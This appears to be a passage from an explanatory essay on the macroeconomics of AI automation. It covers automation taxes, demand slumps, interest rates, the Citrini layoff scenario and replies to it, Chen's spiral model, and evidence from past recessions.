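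Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, reach a similar policy without relying on lost sales. They find that in the long run workers would vote for a higher tax on capital than on labour, with the money funding a partial basic income.

### Other reasons to slow automation down

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) makes a case for an automation tax based on displaced workers' limited ability to borrow, rather than on lost customers. Suppose automation cuts a worker's pay by $10,000 a year now, but she will recover most of it once she has moved to another occupation. If she could borrow against her future pay, she could spread the loss over many years. Since she can't, she has to cut her spending when her income is lowest. Firms discount their profits at the market interest rate and ignore how badly she needs the money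 early.

This argument, unlike the demand externality, would still apply to a monopolist. It also does not require firms to lose any sales. The remedy is to slow automation while workers are moving between jobs, then stop intervening.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model of the US economy, the best policy slows automation so that it takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. The tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, but workers in other occupations lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, so the overall gain is only 0.20%. Beraja and Zorzi prove that a tax combined with help for workers changing jobs could in principle make some people better off and nobody worse off, but the policy they simulate has losers.

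The government could instead supplement displaced workers' wages. To help them as much as the tax does, it would have to give them about $20,000 each, on average, over time. The total would be far more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its programme for workers who lose their jobs because of trade.

In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) justify a tax on robots by its effect on inequality. Robots in their model replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. The tax narrows the pay gap between the two groups, which makes it easier to redistribute income through the ordinary tax system. The tax is worthwhile only while people who chose routine occupations, and can no longer change, are still working. The best rate is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after that, and zero once those workers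 have retired.

They reject Bill Gates's argument that governments should tax robots to replace the revenue they lose when routine jobs disappear. In their model, automation raises output and total tax revenue, so governments have no lost revenue to replace. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* makes a version of Gates's argument. Which view is right depends on whether other taxes collect enough from the extra output to replace the lost payroll tax.

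Costinot and Werning (2018), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, consider taxing technology to reduce inequality. According to MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?*, they estimate that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They find the tax may need to fall as automation spreads, even though inequality is increasing.

The AI Layoff Trap's illustration has a much larger tax, 0.30 on a task that AI does for 0.30, which doubles the price of using AI. The smaller taxes come from models of robots and routine jobs, so AI could well justify a higher tax than they suggest. But the size of the larger tax depends mostly on two numbers that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas chose for illustration, the share of income that workers spend in their own industry (half) and the share of lost pay that they recover (30%). If workers spent a tenth of their income in the industry, the tax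 would be 0.06.

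## When does a fall in wages cause a slump in the whole economy?

In most models of the whole economy, a fall in wages causes a slump only if something keeps interest rates too high. Otherwise, lower rates make up for the lost spending, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's case for a tax no longer holds.

### How lower interest rates replace lost spending

In the first worked example, the shift from wages to profits left owners wanting to save 25 a year and firms wanting to invest only 20. Savers then have more to lend than borrowers want, so they have to accept a lower interest rate. A central bank can speed this up by cutting its own rate.

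Borrowing and spending depend on the real interest rate, which is the rate borrowers pay minus the inflation they expect. A firm that expects a new warehouse to earn 4% a year after inflation won't borrow at a real rate of 5%, but it will at 3%. Owners may also spend more when saving earns them less.

Suppose each cut of one percentage point in the real interest rate leads firms to invest 3 more and owners to spend 1 more. A cut of 1.25 points then raises investment to 23.75 and owners' spending to 26.25. Workers spend 50, so total spending is back at 100 and firms can sell everything they make. The natural rate of interest is the real rate at which total spending equals potential output. It has fallen by 1.25 points, and the actual rate has fallen by the same amount. The economy avoids a slump, although workers still earn 50 instead of 60.

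The actual interest rate does not always follow. A central bank may leave its rate alone because it hasn't yet recognised the problem, or because inflation is already too high. It may also have no room to cut, because few savers will accept a deposit rate far below zero when they can hold cash, which pays no interest. This floor is called the zero lower bound. If people expect 2% inflation, the lowest real rate is about −2%. The floor is a practical problem, since the Federal Reserve kept its rate close to zero for seven years after the 2008 crisis.

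Households that cannot borrow make the adjustment harder. When someone has just lost her job and no bank will lend to her, her spending depends on her pay. A lower interest rate then helps her only if someone else borrows, for instance to build a warehouse, and hires her. The more households are in this position, the further the rate has to fall to get everyone else to spend the missing 5.

### A shift of three points and a 7% slump

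Fornaro and Wolf analyze the economy both with a constant real interest rate and with one that adjusts. In their model, workers spend everything they earn and never borrow, while capitalists, the richest tenth, own all the capital. Capitalists value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. At the start, they spend about 1 cent a year of each extra dollar of wealth, close to Beach and colleagues' estimate for high earners.

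AI then lets capital do more tasks, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 43%, with half of the remaining rise coming each year. If everyone stayed in work, output would end up 10% higher.

Suppose the central bank keeps the real rate at its original 5.5%. Workers spend exactly what they earn, so capitalists' income must equal the rest of spending, which is their own consumption plus investment. At a given interest rate, both depend only on capitalists' income, and in this model only one level of that income makes the two sides equal. That level was 40 before AI, so it is still 40 afterwards.

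But 40 is now 43% of output, so output must be 40 / 0.43, or 93, a fall of 7%. Workers receive the other 57%, or 53, which is about 12% less than the 60 they started with. The same rule applied in the first worked example, where capital's share rose from 40% to 50% and output fell to 40 / 0.5 = 80.

The 7% can also be calculated in rounds. Workers first lose 3 in wages, which they would have spent. Each 1 of lost sales then reduces wages, and therefore spending, by another 0.57, so the total fall in sales is 3 / (1 − 0.57), or about 7.

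The model's equations imply that employment falls by about 13%, more than output, because capital has taken over some of the work. People who keep their jobs earn about 1% more in real terms, so workers' losses in this slump come entirely from unemployment, unlike in Wicksell's example, where everyone kept working for lower wages.

Firms' private interests conflict with their joint interests, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe. With Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, a producer that automates can cut its price by 23% and sell about a fifth more units, while producers that change nothing sell 7% to 8% fewer. If capital were less than about 7% cheaper than workers, even the producers that automated would sell fewer units than before. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

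### The same technology with full employment

In the second case, the central bank sets whatever interest rate keeps everyone employed. The table compares the long-run results, which follow from the model's equations.

| | Before AI | Real rate held at 5.5% | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of income | 40% | 43% | 43% |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Workers' income and spending | 60 | 53 | 63 |
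| Capitalists' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Capitalists' consumption | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 36 |
| Real return on capital | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

Investment leads the boom. Firms need 23% more capital to get the full benefit of automation, and building it takes years. In the first year, output rises by less than 1%, but the labour share has already dropped by 1.5 percentage points, so workers' income falls by about 2%. Total consumption falls too. Workers' income rises above its old level only once enough capital is in place, and they end up 4.5% better off. Capitalists' income rises by 18%.

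Nearly all of capitalists' extra income goes into investment, which rises from 29 to 36 while their consumption hardly changes. This is what Albrecht meant when he said that savings finance investment, and in this model they do as long as the interest rate is free to move. The last row of the table shows that capital earns a lower rate of return in the boom than in the slump. There is more capital in the boom, so each unit earns less, although owners earn more in total. A fall in the return on capital is therefore not a reliable sign of weak demand.

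Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers highly speculative. They chose a 10% rise in output as a compromise between Acemoglu's low estimate and much higher ones. They also leave out the possibility that AI speeds up research. If it did, and people expected faster growth for decades, firms would invest more and capitalists would consume more straight away, so AI might raise demand instead of lowering it. Fornaro and Wolf acknowledge that this omission makes their perspective pessimistic, and they do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

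The slump would also be smaller if workers didn't spend every dollar they earn. If they cut their spending by only 65 cents for each dollar they lose, owners spend 16 cents of each dollar they gain, and investment doesn't change, the same three-point shift reduces output by about 2.6%, which would be a much milder recession.

### Why prices rise first

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, AI raises inflation for the first few years. Many people expect it to reduce inflation by making production cheaper, as did Kevin Warsh, a candidate to chair the Federal Reserve when Fornaro and Wolf were writing.

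After automation, firms have fewer tasks for people to do, so they will keep everyone employed only if real wages fall. In the model, they have to fall by about 2% in the first year. But employers rarely cut wages in money terms. Even when employment is 10% below full employment, money wages in the model fall by only about 1% a year. So real wages have to fall through higher prices, and inflation rises to about 2 percentage points above target.

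The productivity effect works in the other direction and pushes inflation down, because cheaper production lowers prices. Which effect is larger depends on how much better AI is than the people it replaces. So-so automation, where AI is only slightly better, is therefore more inflationary. In the model, the productivity effect grows as firms build more capital, and inflation later drops slightly below target.

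A central bank that refused to accept any extra inflation would have to keep interest rates high at the start. In the model, employment is about 4% below its full level in the first year under this policy. The economy would have fast productivity growth, upward pressure on prices and scarce jobs, an unusual combination that a central bank could easily misread.

Spending on building AI may also push prices up early on. According to Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), capital investment by the largest US technology companies exceeded their earnings from operations in the third quarter of 2025, which had never happened before. AI was using resources faster than it was producing returns. While that continues, an economy can have too much spending even if some workers are already losing pay because of AI.

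### Unemployment without lost customers

Automation can cause unemployment even when it doesn't move income from people who spend to people who save. In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) model an economy where one sector adopts AI and the other doesn't. All households in the model are alike, so no such shift in income can occur. The AI sector still sheds workers because it needs fewer of them and wages cannot fall.

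The central bank can restore those jobs by cutting its rate, but lower rates raise spending everywhere. The other sector already has all the workers it needs, so extra spending there mostly raises prices. To bring the AI sector back to full employment, the central bank has to cut its rate by 3.34 percentage points if AI replaces workers, and by 1.48 points if AI has the same effect on output but makes workers more productive at the same tasks. A central bank whose rate was 3% could make only the smaller cut without going below zero.

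A larger AI sector does not change the gap between the interest rates that the two sectors need, but it can make the problem harder to detect. If AI makes workers more productive, prices fall in the sector that adopts it. Once that sector is large enough, overall inflation can be zero while prices rise in the rest of the economy. If AI replaces workers, prices rise in both sectors as the central bank tries to restore jobs, so the problem is easier to see in overall inflation.

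Brault and colleagues also warn that prolonged low interest rates could delay a necessary change by supporting jobs at wages that firms will not go on paying. In their model, then, unemployment after automation is not evidence that firms have lost their customers. A central bank would have to distinguish weak spending from a permanent fall in demand for certain workers, because low rates are a good remedy for the first but a poor one for the second.

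Low interest rates might also encourage firms to automate, because they make it cheaper to borrow for machines but don't make employees cheaper. Fornaro and Wolf's earlier paper, *Monetary Policy in the Age of Automation* (2021), includes this effect. In its model, a rate cut creates jobs by raising spending, but it also raises productivity, so firms need fewer people to meet the same demand. Either effect on jobs can be larger. Their 2026 model leaves out the effect of rates on automation by assuming that firms always automate every task they can, so it may overstate how many jobs a rate cut would save.

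Share ownership can also affect whether firms give automated tasks back to people. *The Dampened Automation Buffer* (Ferlaino, 2026) compares an economy where everyone owns shares with one where only capitalists do. Workers without shares lose nothing directly when profits fall, so they can hold out for higher wages. Labour then costs more, so firms give fewer tasks back.

### When the rate cannot fall far enough

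In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the natural rate rises at first because firms want to borrow heavily for new capital. This rise can disappear if firms find it costly to increase investment quickly. Once the capital is in place, investment slows and workers' weak spending starts to matter. The natural rate then falls from 5.5% to about 4.7%.

That is still far above zero, but it is the return on buildings and machines, which are hard to sell quickly. Safe bonds pay less. When Fornaro and Wolf set the gap between the two at 5 percentage points, the natural rate on bonds starts at 0.5% and falls to about −0.4%. They assume that the central bank cannot push the real rate below zero, so the economy gets stuck in a liquidity trap.

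The missing 0.4 points make a large difference. With the rate stuck at zero, long-run output in the model is only about 2% above its starting point instead of 10%, and employment is about 6% below its full level. Unemployment alone understates the loss, because firms that expect weak sales also invest less, which reduces what the economy could produce even at full employment.

This result relies on the simplifying assumption that the real rate cannot go below zero, which amounts to assuming that the policy rate cannot go below zero and that people expect no inflation. If people expected 2% inflation, the central bank could lower the real rate to −2%, so −0.4% would be well within its range. A three-point shift in the labour share would then not cause a trap by itself.

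A larger shift could still cause a slump. If the natural rate started at 1% and fell in proportion to the labour share, the labour share would have to drop by roughly ten points to bring the rate to −2%. The US labour share has dropped by about that much, but over the four decades since the 1980s. A recession or a crash in AI investment would also lower the natural rate, so a large loss of wages would be most dangerous when rates were already low.

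### Labour's share and the natural rate since 1970

*The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by Sophia Cho and New York Fed president John Williams, compares the US labour share with estimates of the natural rate of interest from 1970 to 2025. Both have fallen since 2000, with estimates of the natural rate dropping from between 2.5% and 4% to about 1%.

Two series that both drift downwards can look related by chance, so Cho and Williams tested whether the natural rate and the labour share are cointegrated, meaning that they have a stable long-run relationship. They found strong evidence that they are. When the natural rate is one point higher, the labour share tends to be about 2.5 points higher, and when the labour share departs from the level this implies, half of the gap closes in about nine months. The link is nearly as strong in data ending in 2005, before the labour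 share fell sharply after the 2007–2009 recession.

Fornaro and Wolf cite the historical data as consistent with their model, and the sizes are fairly close. When the labour share falls by three points, the natural rate falls by a little under one point in the model and by about 1.2 points in the data.

But Cho and Williams treat the labour share as depending on the natural rate, rather than the reverse. They also think that other changes probably drive both. Slower growth gives firms less reason to invest, and longer lives give people more reason to save for retirement, so both lower the natural rate. Some theories predict that the same two changes also lower the labour share. The correlation would look much the same under any of these explanations, so it can't be used to tell which is right. Economists also can't observe the natural rate directly, so they infer it from output, inflation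 and actual interest rates.

The effects of AI could eventually help distinguish between the explanations. If growth links the two series, an AI boom should raise the natural rate and perhaps the labour share too. But the labour share would fall if automation links them, and the natural rate would fall too once the investment boom had passed. The past 50 years are a poor guide to an economy with fast growth and a falling labour share, because growth mostly slowed while labour's share declined.

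### Paying employers to keep people

When interest rates can't do enough, governments can act on wages directly. Fornaro and Wolf propose an employment subsidy, in which the government pays part of each employer's wage bill with money raised by taxing capitalists. A cut in taxes on labour would have the same effect.

If people do a share 1 − *J* of the tasks and the government pays a fraction *s* of wages, workers receive

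(1 − *J*) / (1 − *s*)

of national income. With people doing 57% of tasks, a 5% subsidy brings the labour share back to 0.57 / 0.95, or 60%. When output is 100, the subsidy costs 3 a year, exactly the income that automation had moved to capitalists. In the simplest version of the model, where investment never changes, this subsidy would return output to about 100 instead of leaving it at 93, without any change in interest rates.

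The subsidy also eases the early inflation problem. Firms keep people on only if labour gets cheaper, and a subsidy can lower employers' labour costs without prices rising as much. Ordinary stimulus, such as sending cheques to households, would raise spending but not lower those costs.

In the model, a 5% wage subsidy does not stop firms from automating, because capital starts out about 23% cheaper than people at the tasks it can do. The subsidy only leads firms to make more use of the tasks that people still do. Fornaro and Wolf want to keep the extra output from automation and make sure that someone buys it, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax is meant to reduce the number of automated tasks.

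Extra income for workers can reduce or increase investment, depending on when they receive it. At full employment, workers buy more, but the economy has no spare capacity to meet the extra demand. The central bank then has to raise interest rates, so firms invest less. This slows the building of the capital on which workers' later gains depend. In a slump, the extra spending puts idle people and equipment back to work, new capital becomes more profitable, and firms invest more.

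The subsidy is therefore most clearly useful once interest rates are stuck at zero. In the first years of a boom, it holds inflation down but also reduces investment somewhat, and a government would have to judge whether inflation or weaker investment was the more urgent problem.

### More than two kinds of household

Dividing people into workers who save nothing and capitalists who don't work leaves out most of the middle class. Heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (HANK) models include many households with different incomes and savings, and wages or prices that change slowly. In these models, interest rate cuts tend to raise consumer spending mainly by creating jobs for people who spend most of what they earn, and much less by leading households to save less.

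This group includes Hyunjoon Lim's *Automation, Income Distribution, and Aggregate Demand in a Two-Asset HANK Model* (2026), which Fornaro and Wolf cite as a variant of their idea. In a two-asset model, households can hold wealth in a form they can spend at once, such as a bank account, or in one that earns more but is costly to access, such as a house or a pension. A family with a $600,000 house and $2,000 in the bank is wealthy, but it may have to cut its spending as soon as its pay falls.

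The effect of AI on demand could be larger than a count of poor households suggests, because well-paid office workers often have most of their wealth in houses and pensions, which they can't easily spend. And if profits from AI mainly raise the value of pension funds, many of the people who benefit won't spend the money for years. On the other hand, some workers in a two-asset model have money in the bank, which limits the fall in demand.

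Erhan Bayraktar's model also has many kinds of household, but its prices adjust freely, so it produces its results without a slump. In the first version of the paper, *The Demand Externality of Automation* (2026), Bayraktar presented the effect of automation on household spending as the central issue. The version revised and renamed in July is the paper on incomplete markets described earlier. In it, Bayraktar warns against attributing the model's bad outcomes to "a standalone aggregate-demand force".

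The table shows how the paper's bad and good scenarios differ in the long run from the same economy without automation.

| | Bad scenario | Good scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Capital | −20% | +63% |

Consumption falls by half in the bad scenario, more than twice as much as output. The main reason is obsolescence, since Bayraktar assumes 19% of equipment needs replacing each period instead of 6%. Replacement takes 11% of output without automation and about 35% at roughly the level of automation firms choose. The economy still has enough buyers for its output, but much more of that output goes to replacing equipment, which leaves less for households.

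The assumption about skills matters almost as much. With the same amount of automation, consumption is 46% higher if AI doesn't affect workers' chances of moving up or down in skill than if it pushes them down, and 91% higher if it helps them move up. Nobody yet has good estimates of either effect, so the size of the loss depends more on the assumptions than on evidence about AI.

In the good scenario, low-skilled households with little wealth still consume 17% less than they would without automation, although total consumption is 18% higher. They would have reason to oppose automation even though the economy has no shortage of demand and wastes no resources.

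Bayraktar roughly tests where the United States stands by tracing the effects of one dollar of extra wealth from AI profits. Owners spend 1.6 cents of it, workers in general gain 0.5 cents, and the workers most exposed to AI lose 2.5 cents. The gains offset 86% of the loss, which puts the economy just on the slump side of the boundary. But only the first figure comes from data on ownership and spending. Bayraktar chose the other two to see how sensitive the result was, and it reverses if workers in general gain 0.9 cents instead of 0.5.

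## Does weak demand slow further automation or speed it up?

A slump reduces firms' orders and can also change what they pay for labour and capital. These changes all affect whether firms automate further, but not all in the same direction.

### One firm's calculation

The automated ordering system in the first section cost a firm 90 a year and saved 1 on every order. Suppose it costs 450 to buy and install and loses 15% of its value each year, and the required return, the return investors demand before they will finance new capital, is 5%. The system then costs 450 × (0.05 + 0.15) = 90 a year. It saves 1 per order because a person costs 1.50 per order and running the system costs 0.50.

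The firm's yearly gain is

*Q*(*w* − *c*) − *P*(*r* + δ),

where *Q* is the number of orders, *w* the labour cost per order, *c* the running cost per order, *P* the purchase price, *r* the required return and δ the share of its value that the system loses each year. The table shows what happens to this gain if orders fall by a tenth.

| | Orders | Labour cost per order | Required return | Yearly gain |
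|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the slump | 100 | 1.50 | 5% | +10 |
| Orders fall | 90 | 1.50 | 5% | 0 |
| Wages fall too | 90 | 1.40 | 5% | −9 |
| Wages hold, capital gets cheaper | 90 | 1.50 | 2% | +13.5 |
| Wages fall, capital gets cheaper | 90 | 1.40 | 2% | +4.5 |
| Wages hold, capital gets dearer | 90 | 1.50 | 8% | −13.5 |

Orders fall by the same amount in every row after the first, but the gain ranges from −13.5 to +13.5. If the required return falls to 2% and wages stay the same, the firm has more reason to automate than before the slump. The required return can also rise in a slump, even while the central bank cuts its rate, because nervous lenders charge risky borrowers more.

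The number of orders matters less when the firm rents AI and pays per order. A service costing 1.30 per order would save 20 a year on 100 orders and 18 on 90. Fewer orders shrink the saving, but only lower wages or a higher price for the AI could turn it into a loss.

Weak demand also discourages the automation that firms buy in order to grow. A slump could therefore reduce total automation while increasing the share that replaces people.

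The formula does not include pressure on profits. A firm that had already made every worthwhile investment would have none left to make when its profits fell. Pressure matters only if the firm had been passing up savings, perhaps because its managers disliked layoffs or because reorganising would have interrupted work on a full order book. A slump weakens both reasons, but it also leaves the firm with less cash and makes lenders more cautious. The firm may therefore be more willing to automate but less able to pay for it.

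### When owners' saving finances more automation

Automation itself can make capital cheaper. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Ricardo Caballero (2026) models an economy where workers spend all their wages and owners save more of their income as they get richer. AI capital does workers' tasks, so as this capital accumulates, income shifts to owners, who save more and require a lower return.

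Adding capital normally lowers the return on it, because there are only so many workers to use the equipment. AI postpones this by supplying labour to go with the equipment. A firm that adds warehouses and AI to run them can keep earning the same return on both.

In Caballero's numerical illustration, every 100 units of capital earn 8.90 a year while AI is spreading. At the start of that phase, owners need 9.04 to cover depreciation and their required return, so the investment isn't worthwhile. By the end, they are rich enough to accept 8.68, so the investment becomes worthwhile.

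The economy can therefore settle in either of two states. The table compares them using the model's equations and Caballero's illustrative numbers, which he did not fit to data.

| | Before AI spreads | After AI spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 100 | 133 |
| Output | 100 | 111 |
| Wages | 100 | 104 |
| Workers' share of income | 67% | 62% |
| Real interest rate | 3.0% | 2.6% |

Investors who judge returns correctly won't finance the move from the first state to the second, because the return on AI capital is too low at the start. A temporary overvaluation can bring about the move. If investors believe that AI capital earns an extra return, its price rises above the cost of installing more of it, and firms invest. The belief then fades as the extra return fails to appear.

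The outcome depends on how much capital firms have built when investors' mistaken belief fades. In the illustration, once the capital stock has grown by about 11%, owners are rich enough for investment to continue without the belief. Prices still fall, but the capital remains and the economy moves on to the second state. If the belief fades too early, prices crash and the economy drifts back to where it began. Caballero assumes that investors initially expect an extra 5 percentage points a year. The transition succeeds if that belief takes 20 years to halve and fails if it takes one.

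Caballero changed this argument during 2026. In the earlier version, a loss of confidence could set off a self-fulfilling crash. In the July revision, a given stock of capital has only one correct path for prices, and the boom ends because investors learn from disappointing results. In the revised version, a boom that ends this way can still succeed if the disappointment comes late enough.

Caballero's model has no shortage of demand, because everyone has a job and owners invest whatever they don't spend on themselves. In the first worked example, the same kind of extra saving left firms with goods they couldn't sell. So saving that weakens consumer spending can also fund the next round of automation, as long as the required return can fall. Because the model has no unemployment, wages never drop below their starting level even after a crash, a protection that workers in a real crash wouldn't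 have.

Caballero cites a finding by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term US government bond yields fall around major AI model releases. This fits his prediction of lower interest rates in the long run, but yields would also fall if investors expected AI to weaken consumer spending.

In his account, capital gets cheaper only late, because heavy investment pushes up the interest rate during the boom. Other economists also expect AI to make capital more expensive at first. Krugman, in *No, AI Doesn't Justify Lower Interest Rates*, accepts that faster productivity growth would by itself reduce inflation, but argues that the investment it brings can overheat the economy and cause shortages of goods such as memory chips.

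Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate that the chance of an AI boom raises the risk-free interest rate by about half a percentage point. They estimate that it also raises the extra return investors want for holding shares by about three points, because growth would be fast on average but very uncertain. Adding both to the 5% in the ordering example gives a required return of 8.5%, at which the system would lose nearly 6 a year even with all 100 orders.

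### Citrini's spiral

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini Research, 2026) contains a fictional memo about AI layoffs, which its authors call a scenario and not a prediction. In it, the first layoffs raise profits and share prices, and companies spend the savings on AI. Displaced office workers take lower-paid jobs and push down wages in those jobs too. One product manager goes from $180,000 a year at a software company to $45,000 driving for Uber. People who still have office jobs save more in case they are laid off next.

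High earners keep spending for two or three quarters by drawing on savings, which hides the damage. Sales then fall, and firms that sell to consumers buy more AI to protect their margins. By the second quarter of 2027, the economy is in recession. Loans to software companies go bad, life insurers that hold those loans get into trouble, and by June 2028 investors are worrying about $13 trillion of mortgages.

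According to the memo, people expected weak demand to slow the building of AI, but it didn't, because companies paid for AI with money saved on wages. The company in the memo's example (see the first section) saves $15 million by replacing staff with AI. A spiral requires weak sales to cause more automation, but the example doesn't show this, because the company would save the same amount in a boom.

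The same example gives a rough estimate of the change in demand. Using the estimates from earlier, workers who lose $30 million cut their spending by 65 cents per dollar lost, or $19.5 million. The company pays AI suppliers $15 million more and makes $15 million more profit, and its owners spend between 16 and 54 cents of each dollar of that profit. If the suppliers spend everything they receive on chips, electricity and staff, the effect on total spending ranges from a $2 million fall to a $4 million rise. If they keep half as profit for their own owners, total spending falls by up to $8 million. The spiral therefore depends on what AI companies do with their revenue, which the memo hardly covers.

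### The replies to Citrini

Most critics attack the memo's account of demand. Albrecht points out that the large technology companies' spending on data centres is investment demand, which absorbs owners' savings. But investment has to rise to replace lost consumer spending. In the memo, these companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, or $600 billion to $800 billion a year. Citadel Securities already put AI investment at $650 billion in early 2026, so the increase would be at most $150 billion.

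The memo's ten-point fall in the labour share would move roughly $3 trillion a year from workers to owners. If workers cut spending by 65 cents for each dollar they lost and owners spent 16 cents of each dollar they gained, consumer spending would fall by about $1.5 trillion. If owners spent 54 cents, it would fall by about $350 billion. Even the smaller fall is more than twice the increase in AI investment, so other spending would have to make up the rest. Citadel Securities points to a surge in new business applications, but an application doesn't guarantee a business that hires or spends much.

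The journalist Josh Barro responds to the memo's claim that AI agents would destroy the profits of companies such as DoorDash, the food delivery service. If competition wipes out DoorDash's margins, he argues, customers pay less, drivers earn more or restaurants keep more, and whoever gains can spend the difference. On Noahpinion, Noah Smith doubts that agents would destroy those profits. Developers could always have copied DoorDash's app, he writes, but its profits come from being first and from its network of users, which a coding agent can't reproduce. He also objects that Citrini uses no explicit macroeconomic model.

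Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that demand would hold up even if displaced workers never found new jobs. One reason is the Pigou effect, in which people feel richer and spend more because falling prices let their money buy more. The Federal Reserve could also encourage investment by supplying money. Both arguments work better for people with savings than for a displaced worker with a mortgage, whose debt doesn't shrink when prices fall. Total spending may still hold up, because other people could spend more.

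The memo is right that an AI agent could still do the product manager's work for $200 a month if interest rates were cut to zero, but lower rates could restore firms' sales without bringing back her job.

The memo's financial crisis is also hard to reconcile with its spiral. A company that rents AI by the month doesn't need to borrow, but its supplier has to finance data centres, and AI investment increasingly relies on debt. In the memo, share prices fall by 38% and credit markets seize up, yet data-centre spending continues at full pace. More likely, suppliers would struggle to raise money and computing power would become scarcer, which would slow automation.

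### Chen's version, and what makes it spiral

Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, turns the memo's story into a model, which he presents as a stress test and not a forecast. In his central equation, the yearly change in the labour share is

new tasks − direct displacement − β × sales shortfall.

The sales shortfall is the percentage by which sales fall below what firms expected. The number β measures how strongly firms respond by replacing workers. Chen sets it at 0.30, so a 5% shortfall lowers the labour share by an extra 1.5 percentage points a year.

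The model has three possible outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than AI displaces workers, the labour share holds steady or rises. If they don't, the outcome depends on how fast AI's capabilities grow. Below a threshold rate, the labour share falls to a lower level and stays there. Above that rate, each fall leads to a larger one, and the labour share reaches zero unless the government intervenes.

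Chen's mathematics doesn't support the explosive outcome very well. Without new tasks, his formula for the threshold is

*f*′ × (1 − β*c*) / (β*c*),

where *c* is the share of wages that workers spend and *f*′ is how strongly better AI displaces labour directly. His own values of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.15 give a threshold of about 44% a year, and new tasks would raise it. But he presents a scenario with 40% growth as an example of the explosive outcome. In the equation that he uses to prove the result, a larger β also pulls the labour share back to its resting level *faster*, which is the opposite of a spiral.

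Chen assumes that β is positive instead of deriving it from firms' decisions. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms choose how much to automate by comparing costs, and weak sales don't change that choice, so β would be zero. β would be negative for a firm that postpones a large purchase until orders recover.

Firms also keep responding only if sales keep falling short of what they expect. A firm that expects sales of 100 and gets 95 responds, but if it then expects 95 and gets 95, it does not respond further, even though sales are still weak.

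A simpler calculation shows how much the total fall in the labour share depends on β and on the central bank. Suppose AI first reduces the labour share by 3 points, each point reduces sales by *g* per cent, and firms respond to every 1% of lost sales by cutting the labour share another β points. After all rounds of this feedback, the labour share has fallen by 3 / (1 − β*g*) points.

| How sales respond | β = −0.3 (firms postpone) | β = 0 | β = 0.3 (Chen) |
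|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates make up for all lost spending (*g* = 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Workers spend 85 cents of each dollar and owners 15 (*g* = 0.7) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Fornaro and Wolf's slump, with the real interest rate held fixed (*g* = 2.3) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 10 |

With Chen's spending figures, the feedback adds less than a point. It becomes explosive only if β*g* reaches 1, which would take a β of about 1.4, or 0.43 in a slump where interest rates can't fall. The spiral therefore requires both that firms automate because sales are weak and that the central bank can't or won't restore spending. If either condition fails, automation may continue for other reasons, but lost sales won't drive it.

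Chen's results are milder than the word "explosive" suggests. When he drew all the parameters at random 2,000 times, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers in the median case, and demand fell by more than 30% in about 14% of the draws. Across 22 groups of occupations, he also found that pay grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. But the same was true between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI could have caused it, and the change between the two periods was not statistically significant.

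### What firms did in past recessions

Nobody has measured β for AI. The nearest evidence is from earlier recessions, when firms could use computers and industrial machines to replace people in routine work, such as bookkeeping and assembly.

Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that nearly all the routine jobs the United States had lost since the mid-1980s disappeared during or close to recessions. Routine jobs lost in earlier recessions had come back, but those lost in the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–2009 did not, which accounts for the slow recovery of total employment after those three recessions.

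The timing fits a positive β, but it has other explanations. Many routine jobs are in manufacturing and construction, which shrink in any recession. Firms may also have bought the technology earlier, while business was good, and waited until orders fell to dismiss the workers it replaced. That would explain how routine jobs could disappear in 2009 even though worldwide sales of industrial robots fell by almost half that year, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

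Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn (2018) provide better evidence in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* They compared online job adverts in US cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit hard with adverts in cities it hit less hard. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised their requirements for education, experience and skills by more, and their requirements were still higher at the end of 2015. Capital investment also rose more in the cities and firms where requirements rose more. The effect was strongest in routine office work, where past automation most resembles what AI does now.

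Since all these cities had the same central bank, differences in its interest rate can't explain the results. Weak local demand seems to have pushed firms to reorganise around technology, as a positive β implies.

Employers might have raised their requirements because so many qualified people were looking for work. In *Downskilling* (2016), Alicia Sasser Modestino, Daniel Shoag and Joshua Ballance found that employers lowered their requirements again as unemployment fell after 2010. Both explanations could be partly right, but a surplus of applicants alone doesn't easily explain the investment that Hershbein and Kahn found.

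The pattern may also be specific to the United States. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, 2017) covers 71 recessions in 17 countries. It found that industries with more routine work, or more exposure to robots, did not recover jobs more slowly than other industries after recent recessions.

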